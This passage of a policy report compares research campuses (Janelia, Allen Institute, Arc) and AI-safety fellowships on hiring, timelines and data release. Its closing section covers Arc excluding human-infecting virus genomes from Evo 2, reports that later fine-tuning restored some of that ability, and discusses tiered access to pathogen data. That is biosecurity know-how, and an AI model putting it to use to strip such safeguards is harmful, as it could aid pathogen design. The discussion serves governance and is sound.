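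Arc chose to be close to universities. Its headquarters are in the Stanford Research Park, and its Core Investigators may hold tenured, tenure-track or adjunct posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Some are already professors when they join. Others are appointed by a university department at about the same time, according to Stanford University's *Stanford collaboration with Arc Institute aims to expand academic, research and funding* (2021). PhD students at all three universities can do their research in Arc's labs.

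John Pluvinage, a neurologist, became Arc's ninth Core Investigator in October 2025 and was also due to join UCSF as an assistant professor. If Arc ended its research in his field, as Janelia has done in two of its own, he would have to find new funding for his lab but would probably keep his job at UCSF.

Arc also funds professors who stay at their universities. In the same round, Arc Institute (2025) named seven Innovation Investigators and 15 winners of its smaller Ignite Awards. The awards total $8.5 million, about a tenth of what Arc spent in 2024, and connect Arc to 22 university labs. The Innovation Investigators can also use Arc's Technology Centers, so their students and postdocs may learn Arc's methods.

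### The Allen Institute hires people who already have PhDs

The Allen Institute relies mainly on staff posts, so it needs students less than a campus made up of small labs does. But it collects more data than its own scientists can analyse, a problem that an AI institute might share. In 2021 it set up the Shanahan Fellowship with the University of Washington to bring people with PhDs in quantitative fields into neuroscience. Allen Institute (2021) put the cost at $9 million over the first five years for up to nine fellows, or about $1 million for each three-year fellowship.

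Fellows have a mentor at each institution. They are employed by the Allen Institute, with a starting salary of $106,780, and hold an affiliate postdoctoral appointment at the university, according to the Allen Institute's *Shanahan Foundation Fellowship at the Interface of Data and Neuroscience*. The university appointment gives them a community of other postdocs and a position on their CV that professors will recognize. It also gives the institute some of the benefits of a university at little cost, without sharing control of the job.

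The institute also appoints early-career university researchers as Next Generation Leaders for three years, and named eight in 2025. They contribute to its research and act as ambassadors for its open data. Because the institute gives its products away, it benefits from having people in other labs who know how to use them.

### Running a lab straight after the PhD

Janelia hired 20 percent of its group leaders straight from their PhDs, without the usual postdoc, and Rubin and O'Shea were pleased enough with them to plan to hire more people with little or no postdoctoral training. Such people rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia had to seek them out. Rubin and O'Shea also hoped that hiring earlier would reach women and members of other underrepresented groups before they gave up on research.

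Arc's version is the Science Fellowship, which fully funds a small lab for five years. Maya Arce, the third fellow, published the main work from her PhD at UCSF in December 2024 and opened her own lab at Arc in September 2025. In a conventional career, she would have spent several more years working on somebody else's questions.

These schemes make more sense at a campus than at most universities, because new leaders don't have to write grants and can get help from expert technical staff. They are also riskier for the scientist. Arc Institute lists a university affiliation for Pluvinage but none for Arce, so the less experienced of the two seems to have less to fall back on. No Science Fellow has yet finished a five-year term, and Janelia has not shown how its early recruits compare with those who did a postdoc first.

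Many research jobs in AI safety don't require a PhD. An institute could let someone lead a small project at 25, provided an experienced researcher nearby has time to tell her when it isn't working.

### What affiliation costs

A tenure-track assistant professor at Arc also has to satisfy a university department, which still values grants, famous journals and sole credit. If she spends three years on a shared dataset and publishes few papers of her own, her department may be unhappy even if Arc is pleased. A joint post therefore weakens Arc's influence over how she works. She may also have students to teach or, like Pluvinage, a clinical specialty to maintain.

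PhD students have a similar conflict, since each needs a thesis that is recognisably her own, and maintaining shared software won't provide one.

Joint hiring also requires two organisations to agree on one person, whereas Janelia can make its own choice. Arc reported that two of its three new Core Investigators in one round came through searches it coordinated with Stanford's pathology and genetics departments. Arc then had eight Core Investigators and hoped to add up to seven more. By late 2025 it had added one, and a joint search with Stanford's bioengineering department was still open. This is weak evidence that universities slow Arc's hiring, because Arc may just be selective. But the bioengineering search needed someone senior enough to be an associate or full professor, expert in one of a few fields, and acceptable to both Arc and the department.

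Universities may also limit the gifts their labs can accept. In Harvard Magazine's *Where the Grass Is Greener* (2025), a scientist who had raised funds for a testing programme at the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre, complained that his home department would not let his own lab accept a $2 million gift. As he understood it, the department worried about setting a bad precedent. One complaint from someone who left Harvard doesn't show how common such refusals are, but a founder should ask about a university's gift rules before signing an agreement with it.

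American universities usually claim the rights to their professors' inventions and limit how much time they can spend working for others. If a professor invents something at an institute, the university and the institute may both have a claim to it, and a company that wants a licence may have to negotiate with both. An AI institute that plans to give its software away needs the university's written permission at the start. An evaluation institute also risks a conflict of interest if it appoints professors from a university that takes research money from a frontier lab.

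### How people enter AI safety research

AI safety has developed its own training system, mostly fellowships that pay people to spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. More than 20 of these programmes have started in the past few years, and organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, according to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* by Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes itself.

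MATS is probably the best-known independent programme. It has offices in Berkeley and London and takes mentors from frontier labs and nonprofits. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships. Kairos and the research centre Constellation run the Generator Residency for people who want to manage organisations, advise donors or build the field in other ways.

| Programme | Length | Intake | Reported outcome |
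|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (winter 2027) | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants (summer 2026) | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | More than 200 since early 2025 | More than 65% published their work; more than 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | Not announced | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |
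| Generator Residency | Three months | 27 (summer 2026) | Too early to say |

The 80 percent figure from MATS (2026) is impressive, but it doesn't show how many people MATS brought into the field. MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants in summer 2026, and people that selective a programme accepts would often have found a job anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, also warns that other programmes may do worse, especially short or remote ones. MATS had 527 alumni when it published the figure. The field now trains about four times that many people a year, so recent fellows probably face more competition for jobs than earlier ones did.

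Anthropic's programme has grown quickly from a planned pilot of 10 to 15 people. If the 35 percent in Anthropic's figures applies to all 200 fellows, about 70 have joined the company, slightly more than the number of people who finished the Allen Mouse Brain Atlas. Fellows choose among projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, so the programme also steers people towards questions the company cares about. Many of these questions are good, and most fellows publish their answers. But people who want to investigate Anthropic's models without later working for Anthropic have fewer places to train.

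OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for independent research and gives fellows mentors, computing and a stipend, but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). A well-funded institute could offer most of this support itself.

The system is weakest after the fellowship. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. They told him that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise new people and therefore hired only those who needed little supervision. Three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close direction. The sample was small, but MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate the limits of the kind of programme it runs.

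MATS partly deals with this by offering extensions of six to 12 months. It recently accepted about 80 percent of the fellows who applied for one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London and offers strong projects up to six more months (Pivotal, 2026). Even the longest of these is much shorter than a typical postdoc.

### What an institute could add

An institute could offer two-year posts to people who have just finished a three-month fellowship. The field already has more than 20 of these fellowships, so another would add little. Two years is long enough for a first project to fail and a second to succeed, and for a supervisor to see how the researcher chooses between them.

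Ten senior researchers with two junior colleagues each could train only ten people a year, using scarce time that could have gone to a larger number of short-term fellows. The case for longer posts is that junior researchers need the most help at the beginning. A three-month fellow leaves just as she is becoming useful, while someone in her second year can help supervise newcomers. The institute would also have to hire its ten senior researchers from other employers, which might at first worsen the shortage elsewhere.

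It could also offer engineering apprenticeships. Some of the people Teichman interviewed wanted fellows to practise working on large shared codebases, which a short solo project doesn't require. At an interpretability institute, an apprentice could start by fixing bugs in the shared toolkit, with a permanent engineer reviewing her changes. After six months she might adapt one part of the toolkit to a new type of model, and by the end of the year she could be responsible for that part.

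AI makes an apprenticeship harder to design. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and said experienced engineers were much better at noticing when AI-written code was badly designed. Apprentices should therefore spend a lot of time reviewing code and deciding how a system should fit together. It is unclear whether people can learn to do this well without first writing a lot of code themselves. An institute also couldn't teach everything frontier labs need, because building safety measures into a commercial model takes experience that people get only at the labs.

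Joint PhDs could follow Janelia's arrangement with Johns Hopkins, in which students take courses at the university for a year, then do research at the institute under two mentors. They would suit theory and new interpretability methods, where a student can work on one question for several years. They would suit evaluation less well, because the models a student studied first could be obsolete before she finished her thesis. Each degree would take about five years, so an institute that planned to spend all its money in ten years would have to stop admitting students about halfway through. It should set aside the money for each student's whole degree when the student starts.

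The founder has to choose how much control to share with a university in return for students and safer careers for her staff. An interpretability institute should probably share some, by offering joint PhDs with one nearby university and letting established professors keep their posts. It should hire its junior leaders without waiting for a department to approve them, and let them compete for outside awards so that they can leave easily. An evaluation institute should employ its leaders full-time, control all its own appointments, and use small grants to get test ideas from professors. Either institute can begin with a few two-year posts for people who have finished an existing fellowship, and add students once it has enough senior staff to supervise them.

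## How long each campus took to produce landmark results

None of these campuses released a landmark result of its own in its first two years. A landmark result here means a finding, tool or dataset that many outside researchers came to use or build on. Janelia took three years to release one such result and 19 to release another.

### When to start and stop counting

Janelia has at least four possible starting dates: the first discussions in 1999, HHMI's decision in 2001, the start of construction in 2003 and the opening in 2006. GCaMP3, the campus's first widely used sensor, came out in December 2009, which was ten, eight, six or three years after those dates. Supporters and critics could therefore choose whichever figure helps their case. The decision is the most useful starting point for a donor, because that is when she commits her money. The opening is better for comparing how fast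 institutes work once they have staff.

The end date is just as flexible. The earliest option is the first release, when outsiders can get the tool or data, often alongside a preprint (a paper posted online before journal review). Journal publication can come much later. Janelia released jGCaMP8, a much faster version of the sensor, in 2020, but Nature did not publish the paper until March 2023, according to Janelia (2023).

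The date an institute first releases a result is a better measure of its speed than the journal publication date, though peer review is still a useful check on quality. In the early 1980s, long before Janelia, Rubin and Allan Spradling found a way to add genes to fruit flies and immediately gave the materials to other labs. Rubin recalled in *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016) that several labs had already confirmed that the method worked by the time their paper came out.

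Wide use matters most, but it is the hardest to assign a date to because it builds up gradually. The Allen Institute says more than 2,100 articles had cited its mouse brain atlas by 2018. Rubin and O'Shea report that the three main GCaMP papers had more than 3,600 citations by 2019. These counts show that other scientists used the work, but not when they started.

The table below counts the years to each result's first release by subtracting calendar years, because several sources give only the year. This makes Arc look slower than it was, since it launched in December 2021. For GCaMP3 and GCaMP6, the table uses the journal date, although some labs may have had copies earlier. The table gives only one starting date each for the Allen Institute and Arc. Their founders must have spent some time planning before that, so only the last column is a fair comparison with Janelia.

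| Result | First release | Journal publication | Years from decision | Years from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute: mouse brain atlas | 2006 | 2007 | 3 | 3 |
| Janelia: GCaMP3 | 2009 | December 2009 | 8 | 3 |
| Janelia: GCaMP6 | 2013 | July 2013 | 12 | 7 |
| Janelia: map of half a fly brain | 2020 | 2020 | 19 | 14 |
| Janelia: jGCaMP8 | 2020 | March 2023 | 19 | 14 |
| Janelia: map of the male fly's central nervous system | October 2025 | September 2026 | 24 | 19 |
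| Arc: bridge recombinases | January 2024 | June 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Arc: Evo | February 2024 | November 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| Arc: Evo 2 | February 2025 | March 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Arc: State | June 2025 | By November 2026 | 4 | 4 |

Not all of Arc's results are landmarks yet. Evo 2 is the strongest candidate. Within about a year, its preprint had more than 200 citations and its models had more than 100,000 downloads from one popular site alone, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. State, which Arc posted as *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (2025), is too new to judge.

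Each campus released its first important result about three years after opening, which is surprising given how different their plans were. The timing was probably similar because all three built on existing methods or data. The Allen Institute made its atlas with an established technique, Janelia's GCaMP3 improved on a sensor from 2001, and Arc trained its models on DNA that others had spent decades sequencing.

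### Why the fly map took four times as long as the atlas

Like the atlas, Janelia's map of the fly brain had a clear endpoint. The team wanted a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows every nerve cell and every connection between them. It began in 2008 and released a map of half the brain in 2020, after 12 years and at least $40 million, according to *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*. A clear endpoint alone therefore probably doesn't explain the atlas's speed.

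The main difference was that nobody yet had a method that could map a fly's brain in enough detail. A fly has more than 100,000 nerve cells, hundreds of times as many as any animal that scientists had mapped in such detail by 2008. Janelia's microscope shaves a very thin layer off the tissue with a beam of ions, images the fresh surface with electrons, and repeats. To image a whole brain, it has to run for a very long time without spoiling the sample. The team spent nearly a decade making it reliable enough to do this, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026).

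Google developed software to trace each cell through the images. It starts from a single pixel and works outwards to find the others that belong to the same cell. People still had to check the results. The half-brain map contained 25,000 nerve cells and 21 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*).

The next map went faster because most of the method now existed. Five years after the first map, Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced one of more than 166,000 nerve cells, over six times as many. It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the full account, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in Cell 11 months later. Checking and labelling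 the cells still takes years of human work, which is now probably the main limit on speed.

The Allen Institute's staff had a much easier start. They had to move a working technique from Texas to Seattle and automate it, which was hard but didn't require an invention. A later project, the Allen Brain Observatory, took about as long as the atlas. According to the Allen Institute, three of its scientists sketched the observatory on a napkin in 2013, and the institute released the first data in 2016. The institute was more than ten years old by then, so having to set itself up from nothing may not have slowed the atlas by much. The observatory also had a ready-made sensor in GCaMP6, which Janelia had published in 2013 after a long project.

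jGCaMP8 falls between these extremes. Its inventors knew exactly what they wanted, a faster sensor, but earlier attempts had all lost brightness or sensitivity in exchange for speed. They replaced one part of the protein with 30 alternatives, found one that helped, and then tested 1,000 mutations with the GENIE team. This took about four years. Loren Looger told Janelia that a single lab would have needed five times as long, if it could have done the work at all. He had no such lab to compare with, so this is an educated guess from someone with a stake in the answer.

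Open inquiry is harder to time because a scientist who asks how the brain makes decisions can't say in advance what would count as finishing. She may learn something important in a year or spend ten years improving the question. A project with a clear endpoint can have a deadline, but its staff are likely to meet it only if they already have a method that works.

### The cost of waiting for a building

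The Allen Institute made its atlas between 2003 and 2006, the same years in which HHMI was building Janelia. It could start work then because it rented a small laboratory. Arc also avoided a long construction project by taking space in the Stanford Research Park.

Constructing the campus accounts for a large part of Janelia's early lag. Five of the eight years between the decision to build and GCaMP3 passed before the campus opened, though Rubin used them to choose research fields and recruit the first group leaders. HHMI could have rented laboratories in the meantime, but temporary labs in several places would have made it harder to create the close-knit culture the campus was meant to foster.

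Construction time matters much less for slow projects. The fly map took 17 years, from its start in 2008 to the complete version in 2025, and would have taken just as long if HHMI had been able to open Janelia immediately.

### Results that arrived with the scientists

Eric Betzig's microscopy is Janelia's most famous achievement, and it shows how easily a new institute can seem to produce results faster than it does. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so neighbouring molecules merge into one spot. Betzig's method switches on only a few fluorescent molecules at a time, records the centre of each blurred spot, and repeats this until the recorded positions form a sharp picture.

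Eric Betzig and another physicist, Harald Hess, built the first version of their microscope in Hess's living room in 2005. They then took it to the National Institutes of Health, where Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz, who would later lead a research area at Janelia, helped them try it on cells. Science published the paper in September 2006, a month before Janelia opened. Janelia had hired Betzig by the time it opened, and he shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

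Janelia deserves credit for recognising Betzig's talent years before the Nobel committee did. It also funded his next work, including a microscope that films living cells with a very thin sheet of light, which damages them less. His group published a paper on the microscope in 2014, eight years after the campus opened, and it is a much better test of Janelia's speed than his Nobel-winning work. Hess also moved to Janelia, where his lab worked on the fly map.

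One of Arc's early results, a DNA-editing system called bridge recombinases, came from the lab of co-founder Patrick Hsu, which was already looking for enzymes that could insert DNA into human cells before Arc existed. The lab posted a preprint about a large collection of these enzymes in November 2021, a month before Arc's launch. They were of a different family from bridge recombinases, so the preprint doesn't show that Hsu had already discovered the bridge system. But his lab already had the people, methods and research question, which a new lab would have needed time to assemble.

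Evo 2 also had a head start. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Arc's team had to select and clean these sequences but not produce them. The team also built on the first Evo and worked with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. State was trained on data from more than 100 million cells that scientists had altered with drugs or genetic changes, and companies and university labs outside Arc had supplied most of that data. Arc is now collecting its own data, so later versions will be a better guide to how long its full approach takes.

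Head starts like these seem to be common. According to the 2024 interviews about newer private institutes, several had launched with mostly finished projects. When such an institute publishes an impressive paper two months after its announcement, the scientists have usually done the work elsewhere. Advertising the institute this way is reasonable because it attracts recruits, but a funder who takes the paper as a sign of the institute's normal pace will be disappointed by the third year.

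Other groups sometimes finish work that an institute began. According to Lab Manager, a Janelia team under Davi Bock captured the 21 million images behind the first complete map of a female fly's brain. Researchers at Princeton and Cambridge turned the images into the map, which they published in 2024, after Bock had moved to the University of Vermont. According to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, another team, partly funded by the US government, published its own map of a fly's whole nervous system in Nature in June 2026. That was three months before Janelia's male map appeared in Cell, but eight months after Janelia had released the data. Which group looks faster depends on whether one measures the time to data release or to publication.

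The simplest way to account for work begun elsewhere is to check when a project's first experiment took place and who paid for it. If another institution paid, the result reflects the quality of the institute's hiring much more than its speed.

### Rubin's forecast

When Janelia opened, Rubin predicted that it would take five years to know a project's direction and ten to know what it had achieved. He told Weir that typical grants required scientists to produce something in three to five years.

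GCaMP arrived well ahead of this forecast. GCaMP3 came out in 2009, two years before Janelia's fifth anniversary, and GCaMP6 in 2013, three years before its tenth. GCaMP3 even met the deadline that Rubin thought a normal grant would have set. Its success is therefore weak evidence that scientists need ten years of protection, though the long series of improvements that followed would have been hard to fund one grant at a time.

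The fly brain map took longer than forecast. In 2018, ten years after the project began, the team still hadn't released a map of even half the brain. After five years, its leaders could probably tell that the microscope was improving, but not whether they would ever produce a map. A strict funder applying Rubin's schedule might have cancelled the project two years before its first big success. Rubin helped lead the project and was also the campus's director, which must have made cancellation less likely than it would have been for a junior group leader with an equally slow idea.

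The date for judging Janelia as a whole kept getting later. In April 2016, Rubin called the results of the first ten years "very encouraging". Three years later, he and O'Shea wrote that it would take another decade for the importance of Janelia's tools to become clear, and that comparing them with the work of university labs would be difficult even then. By that estimate, their importance would become clear in about 2029, 23 years after Janelia opened.

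This partly changes the question. Ten years is long enough to see whether a team has built a good sensor, but discoveries made with it may take much longer, as may agreement about whether they were worth the money. Still, funders should be wary when an institute's own leaders extend the deadline. Rubin's forecast would have been more useful if HHMI had written down in 2006 what it expected to see by 2011 and 2016.

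HHMI has also been impatient at times. It closed 4D Cellular Physiology too early, by Rubin's estimate, to know even whether the research was going in the right direction, so nobody will find out what those labs would have produced at Janelia in ten years.

### Calico and the long wait for drugs

Google founded Calico in September 2013 to study the biology of ageing and develop treatments for age-related diseases. It is a company, now owned by Google's parent Alphabet, so it doesn't have the campuses' duty or incentive to give its results away. It is still a useful comparison because it had a lot of private money, a broad scientific question and permission to take its time. Calico said early on that it didn't expect results for ten years or more.

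The drug company AbbVie partnered with Calico in 2014. The two companies each put in $250 million at first and another $500 million in 2018, according to BioSpace's *AbbVie Ends 11-Year Relationship With Calico, Lays Off 100+*. AbbVie eventually spent about $1.75 billion on the partnership, more than two and a half times what Arc's founding donors pledged.

Calico told Fierce Biotech (*AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*) that the partnership got five drug candidates into clinical development and had more than 20 earlier programmes. One of the five, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, missed the main goal of its trial in early 2025, Asianet Newsable reported. Another, for an inherited kidney disease, was in a Phase 2 trial, according to Calico (2025). Phase 2 trials test whether a drug seems to work and is safe in a limited number of patients. AbbVie has since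 ended the partnership, which was due to run through 2027. It was moving away from pills and similar drugs towards injections and genetic medicines, so it may have left for reasons other than the quality of Calico's science.

Calico has gone twelve years without an approved drug, which is not unusually slow for a company that started from basic biology. Its more avoidable problem was that for its first several years it told other scientists very little about what it was studying, and they began to question whether it had found anything useful. The mouse atlas team also had no finished product for three years, but Paul Allen knew what the team was making and when it was due. When an institute has a distant goal and keeps its progress secret, outsiders can't tell whether its work is slow or has failed.

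Calico is also a better guide than the mouse atlas to the Allen Institute's new gene therapy programme. Calico's history suggests that Ed Lein's team can reach clinical trials but that an effective treatment may still be many years away, so the programme's 14-year commitment looks sensible. Anyone who expects results in three years, as with the atlas, will probably think the programme is failing when it is on schedule.

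### Lags to plan for

These estimates cover the time from when staff have somewhere to work to the first release. They are based on a few successful projects, so they are more likely to be too short than too long.

| Type of work | Time to plan for | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue made with an existing method | 3 years | Mouse brain atlas, Allen Brain Observatory |
| A better version of an existing tool | 3 to 4 years | GCaMP3, jGCaMP8 |
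| An AI model trained mostly on existing data | 2 to 4 years | Evo, Evo 2, State |
| A dataset that first needs a new method | 12 years or more | Map of half a fly brain |
| Open inquiry | 5 years to judge the direction, at least 10 to judge the achievement | Rubin's forecast |
| A treatment for patients | More than 12 years | Calico |

Constructing a purpose-built campus adds three to five years to any of these timelines. A tool can be in wide use within a year of its release, as Evo 2 was, but a funder should expect to wait another decade to learn whether it changed its field.

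The founder has to choose a first project that can finish before her money runs out. With five years of funding, an interpretability institute should rent space and begin with a better version of a toolkit that researchers already use, or with a catalogue if a pilot has shown that the method works. If the team would have to invent the method first, the nearest precedent is the fly map, which took longer than even the eight or so years that Arc's funding would have lasted. The founder shouldn't promise donors that AI research will move faster than biology, though it may. An evaluation institute can start with existing tests while its staff develop better ones, and should aim to publish its first results within a year. In both cases, she should write down at the start what she expects to see after one, three and five years, leaving out anything her recruits had nearly finished before they arrived.

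## Releasing data and tools, and withholding hazardous ones

The founder of a research campus also has to decide who will get what it produces. Janelia, the Allen Institute and Arc all give away most of what they make, though on different terms. Arc also limited what Evo 2 could do, because it planned to let anyone download the model.

### What each campus gives away

The Allen Institute makes its data freely available online. It also shares stem cell lines, software, plasmids (small loops of DNA that carry genes into cells) and instructions for building a microscope that can image a whole brain. Its *terms of use* allow research and other noncommercial uses, and require users to cite the institute. A company that wants to build the data into a product needs written permission. Under a less common clause, people who improve an Allen tool may patent the improvement, but they agree not to sue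 the institute for using a version it developed independently.

The institute releases some of its data before its own papers. The mouse atlas went online a year before its journal article, and a later international project to catalogue human brain cells also released its first data before publication. Laboratory Equipment's *Global Effort to Map the Human Brain Releases First Data* calls this a departure from the usual practice, in which other scientists may wait years for data. The institute doesn't seem to publish figures on how often it releases data early or to promise early release for every dataset.

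Janelia has a stricter written rule. Once its scientists publish a paper, they must give academic and nonprofit scientists the data, software and materials needed to reproduce it, generally within 30 days of a request. HHMI lets them charge for costs such as shipping, but they can't demand co-authorship or ask to read the recipient's manuscript first. If a co-author refuses to share something essential, the Janelia group leader must remove it from the paper or withdraw her own contribution and name. A group leader can't use a paper that breaks the rule as evidence in her own review, which gives HHMI a good way to enforce it.

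The rule applies only after publication, so a lab could keep an unpublished tool to itself for years. HHMI narrowed this gap a little in January 2026, when its *Immediate Access To Research* policy began requiring scientists to post preprints of papers to which HHMI labs made a major contribution.

Janelia relies largely on specialist distributors to get its products to other labs. It sends plasmids to the nonprofit repository Addgene, fruit flies to a stock centre in Bloomington and mice to the Jackson Laboratory. It also puts software on GitHub, shares microscope designs, and works with companies that can make its inventions in large numbers.

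Arc's terms depend on the product. It released Evo 2 under an open-source licence with everything needed to run or retrain it, including the code, the DNA dataset and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). State is free only for noncommercial use, which the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB defines narrowly. Research that a company sponsors doesn't qualify, even if a university lab does the work and nobody expects to make money from it. Arc hopes State will help people discover drugs, and many of those people work for drug companies or get funding from them. Arc may want to charge such users, but the licence will also put some of them off.

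### What giving things away costs

In 2015, Luke Lavis, a chemist who leads a lab at Janelia, was getting more and more emails asking for his lab's unusually bright fluorescent dyes. The lab had patented the chemistry and planned to license it to companies. *What if we just give everything away?* (Lavis, 2021) recounts how the lab instead began sending free samples to anyone who asked. Lavis asked recipients only to cite the lab's paper and to pay for shipping if they could.

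Each sample cost pennies to make, but making and packing the samples took time. Lavis spent his Sunday nights sorting them into bags, and the project later needed an online ordering system, a coordinator and a series of technicians. The samples let biologists try experiments that they might not have risked with an expensive dye. One recipient, now at Brandeis University, told The Scientist that the dyes had saved his project. Lavis could also supply dyes with too few users to interest a company, and he found it easier to talk to students and postdocs when nobody was bargaining over authorship.

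Lavis still gets credit through citations. This works well for a group leader whose employer values tools, but less well for his technicians, because a citation credits the people who wrote the original paper on a dye, not whoever makes later samples.

Releasing data early can hurt staff more than giving away dyes does, because another lab may publish the best finding first. The Allen Institute's *what is open science* acknowledges that whoever announces a discovery first is more likely to win grants and patents. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a small foundation that keeps new datasets private for a time so that the people who made them can publish or apply for patents. Such a delay is fair to a postdoc who will soon need a job, but an institute where staff scientists produce most of the data has less reason to make everyone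 else wait.

### The viruses Arc left out of Evo 2

As with the first Evo, Arc left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. Arc wanted to publish the whole model without enabling people to design viruses that cause human disease. The announcement, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), refers more loosely to excluding "pathogens", but the scientific paper describes leaving out only viruses.

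After the first Evo was released, outside experts warned that people could misuse open models of this kind. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Arc's team then worked with those experts on Evo 2. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her lab also helped, and she became a co-author. Bringing advisers into the team let them influence the model before it was finished, but made them less independent judges of it.

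Arc tested the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its estimates of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to generate such proteins with it, the output was effectively random.

These tests are good evidence about the model as Arc released it, but outsiders with the weights can change it. Brixi and colleagues warned that such changes might undo the effect of the exclusion, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports later research that restored some of the missing ability. Hernandez-Boussard is an author of both papers, which makes the later finding more convincing because she had no obvious reason to understate the value of a safeguard she had worked on.

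The exclusion probably still stops people who lack the skill or patience to get around it. It also makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists who study human viruses for good reasons, such as designing vaccines. Because Arc published the weights, it can't withdraw them if the safeguard proves too weak.

### AI-designed bacteriophages

Scientists at Arc have also used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs produced working viruses that differed substantially from any known in nature. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

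The main precautions were the choice of virus and of training data. A bacteriophage reproduces in bacteria and doesn't infect human cells. The underlying models were trained on bacteriophage genomes but not on the genomes of viruses that infect people.

Biologists often judge an unfamiliar virus by comparing it with its known relatives, but *From prompts to genomes* points out that this works less well the further a design departs from nature. It recommends more safety assessment and more testing of what new designs do, but doesn't call for an end to the work. A broader worry is that methods developed for bacteriophages may eventually work for other viruses. Arc's answer depends heavily on the training exclusion, which looks less reassuring now than it did in early 2025.

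### Openness, tiered access and withheld data

Full openness has a strong record in biology. Other scientists can check a tool, repair it and use it for things its makers never considered, and nobody has to decide who deserves access. Restrictions can do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how rules on pathogen data would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their proposed restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is sensible but only partly solves the problem, because scientists need to have built and practised with their tools before the outbreak starts.

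Tiered access means giving some people more of a tool than others. Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. At the second, users would need an identifiable link to a relevant institution or group, such as a work email address. At the third, they would also have to prove their identity and their membership in the scientific community. At the fourth, they would need a specific project that requires the tool. The checks drop by one level if people use the model through a hosted service instead of downloading it, because the host can watch for misuse.

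Evo 2 closely resembles the scheme's example of a second-level model, which is a general model that was trained on diverse genomes and whose designs nobody has yet tested in the laboratory. Under the scheme, Arc would have checked people's affiliations before letting them download it. Successful laboratory tests of new designs can move a model to a higher level, so the bacteriophages might have justified further checks. Arc could reply that removing the viral genomes had already lowered the risk, but that argument depends on how effective the exclusion was.

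Tiered access costs money for hosting, lawyers and staff to check applications. It also tends to favour users at famous institutions over equally honest users at new or poor ones. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to make the decisions. Academic labs often lack the money and permanent staff to run such a system for years, but a research campus could manage it.

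The third approach is to keep dangerous data away from model developers before training begins. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed early safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels. The vast majority of data falls in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The highest level covers data linking changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater spread, severity or ability to evade immunity. Approved researchers could analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system, and results could leave the system only after being checked.

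*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in Science, similarly argues for narrow limits that governments would regularly reassess. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* would add a review before training, but only for models that would use sensitive data or could be expected to have a dangerous ability. It notes that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk.

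The case for limiting data depends on whether a model needs dangerous data to acquire a dangerous ability. Evo 2 is evidence that it does, since the model performed poorly on human viruses after training without their genomes. But models may learn to generalise from harmless data, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels would then need revision. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says it is still unclear whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens. Limits also work much better on unpublished data, so these proposals concentrate on new datasets.

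An institute can combine these approaches, as Arc did when it withheld data from training and released everything else. I think openness should remain the default, with tiered access for the few tools that would substantially help an attacker. Withholding data from training is a useful extra precaution, but it is a poor reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### What journals accept

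Journals make tiered access harder because most want authors to share their data and tools openly. Several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. Science made an exception in 2025 when it published a study, involving Microsoft, of weaknesses in the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science then set up tiered access to the riskier data and tools. By contrast, Nature published Evo 2 in 2026 with its model and data fully open.

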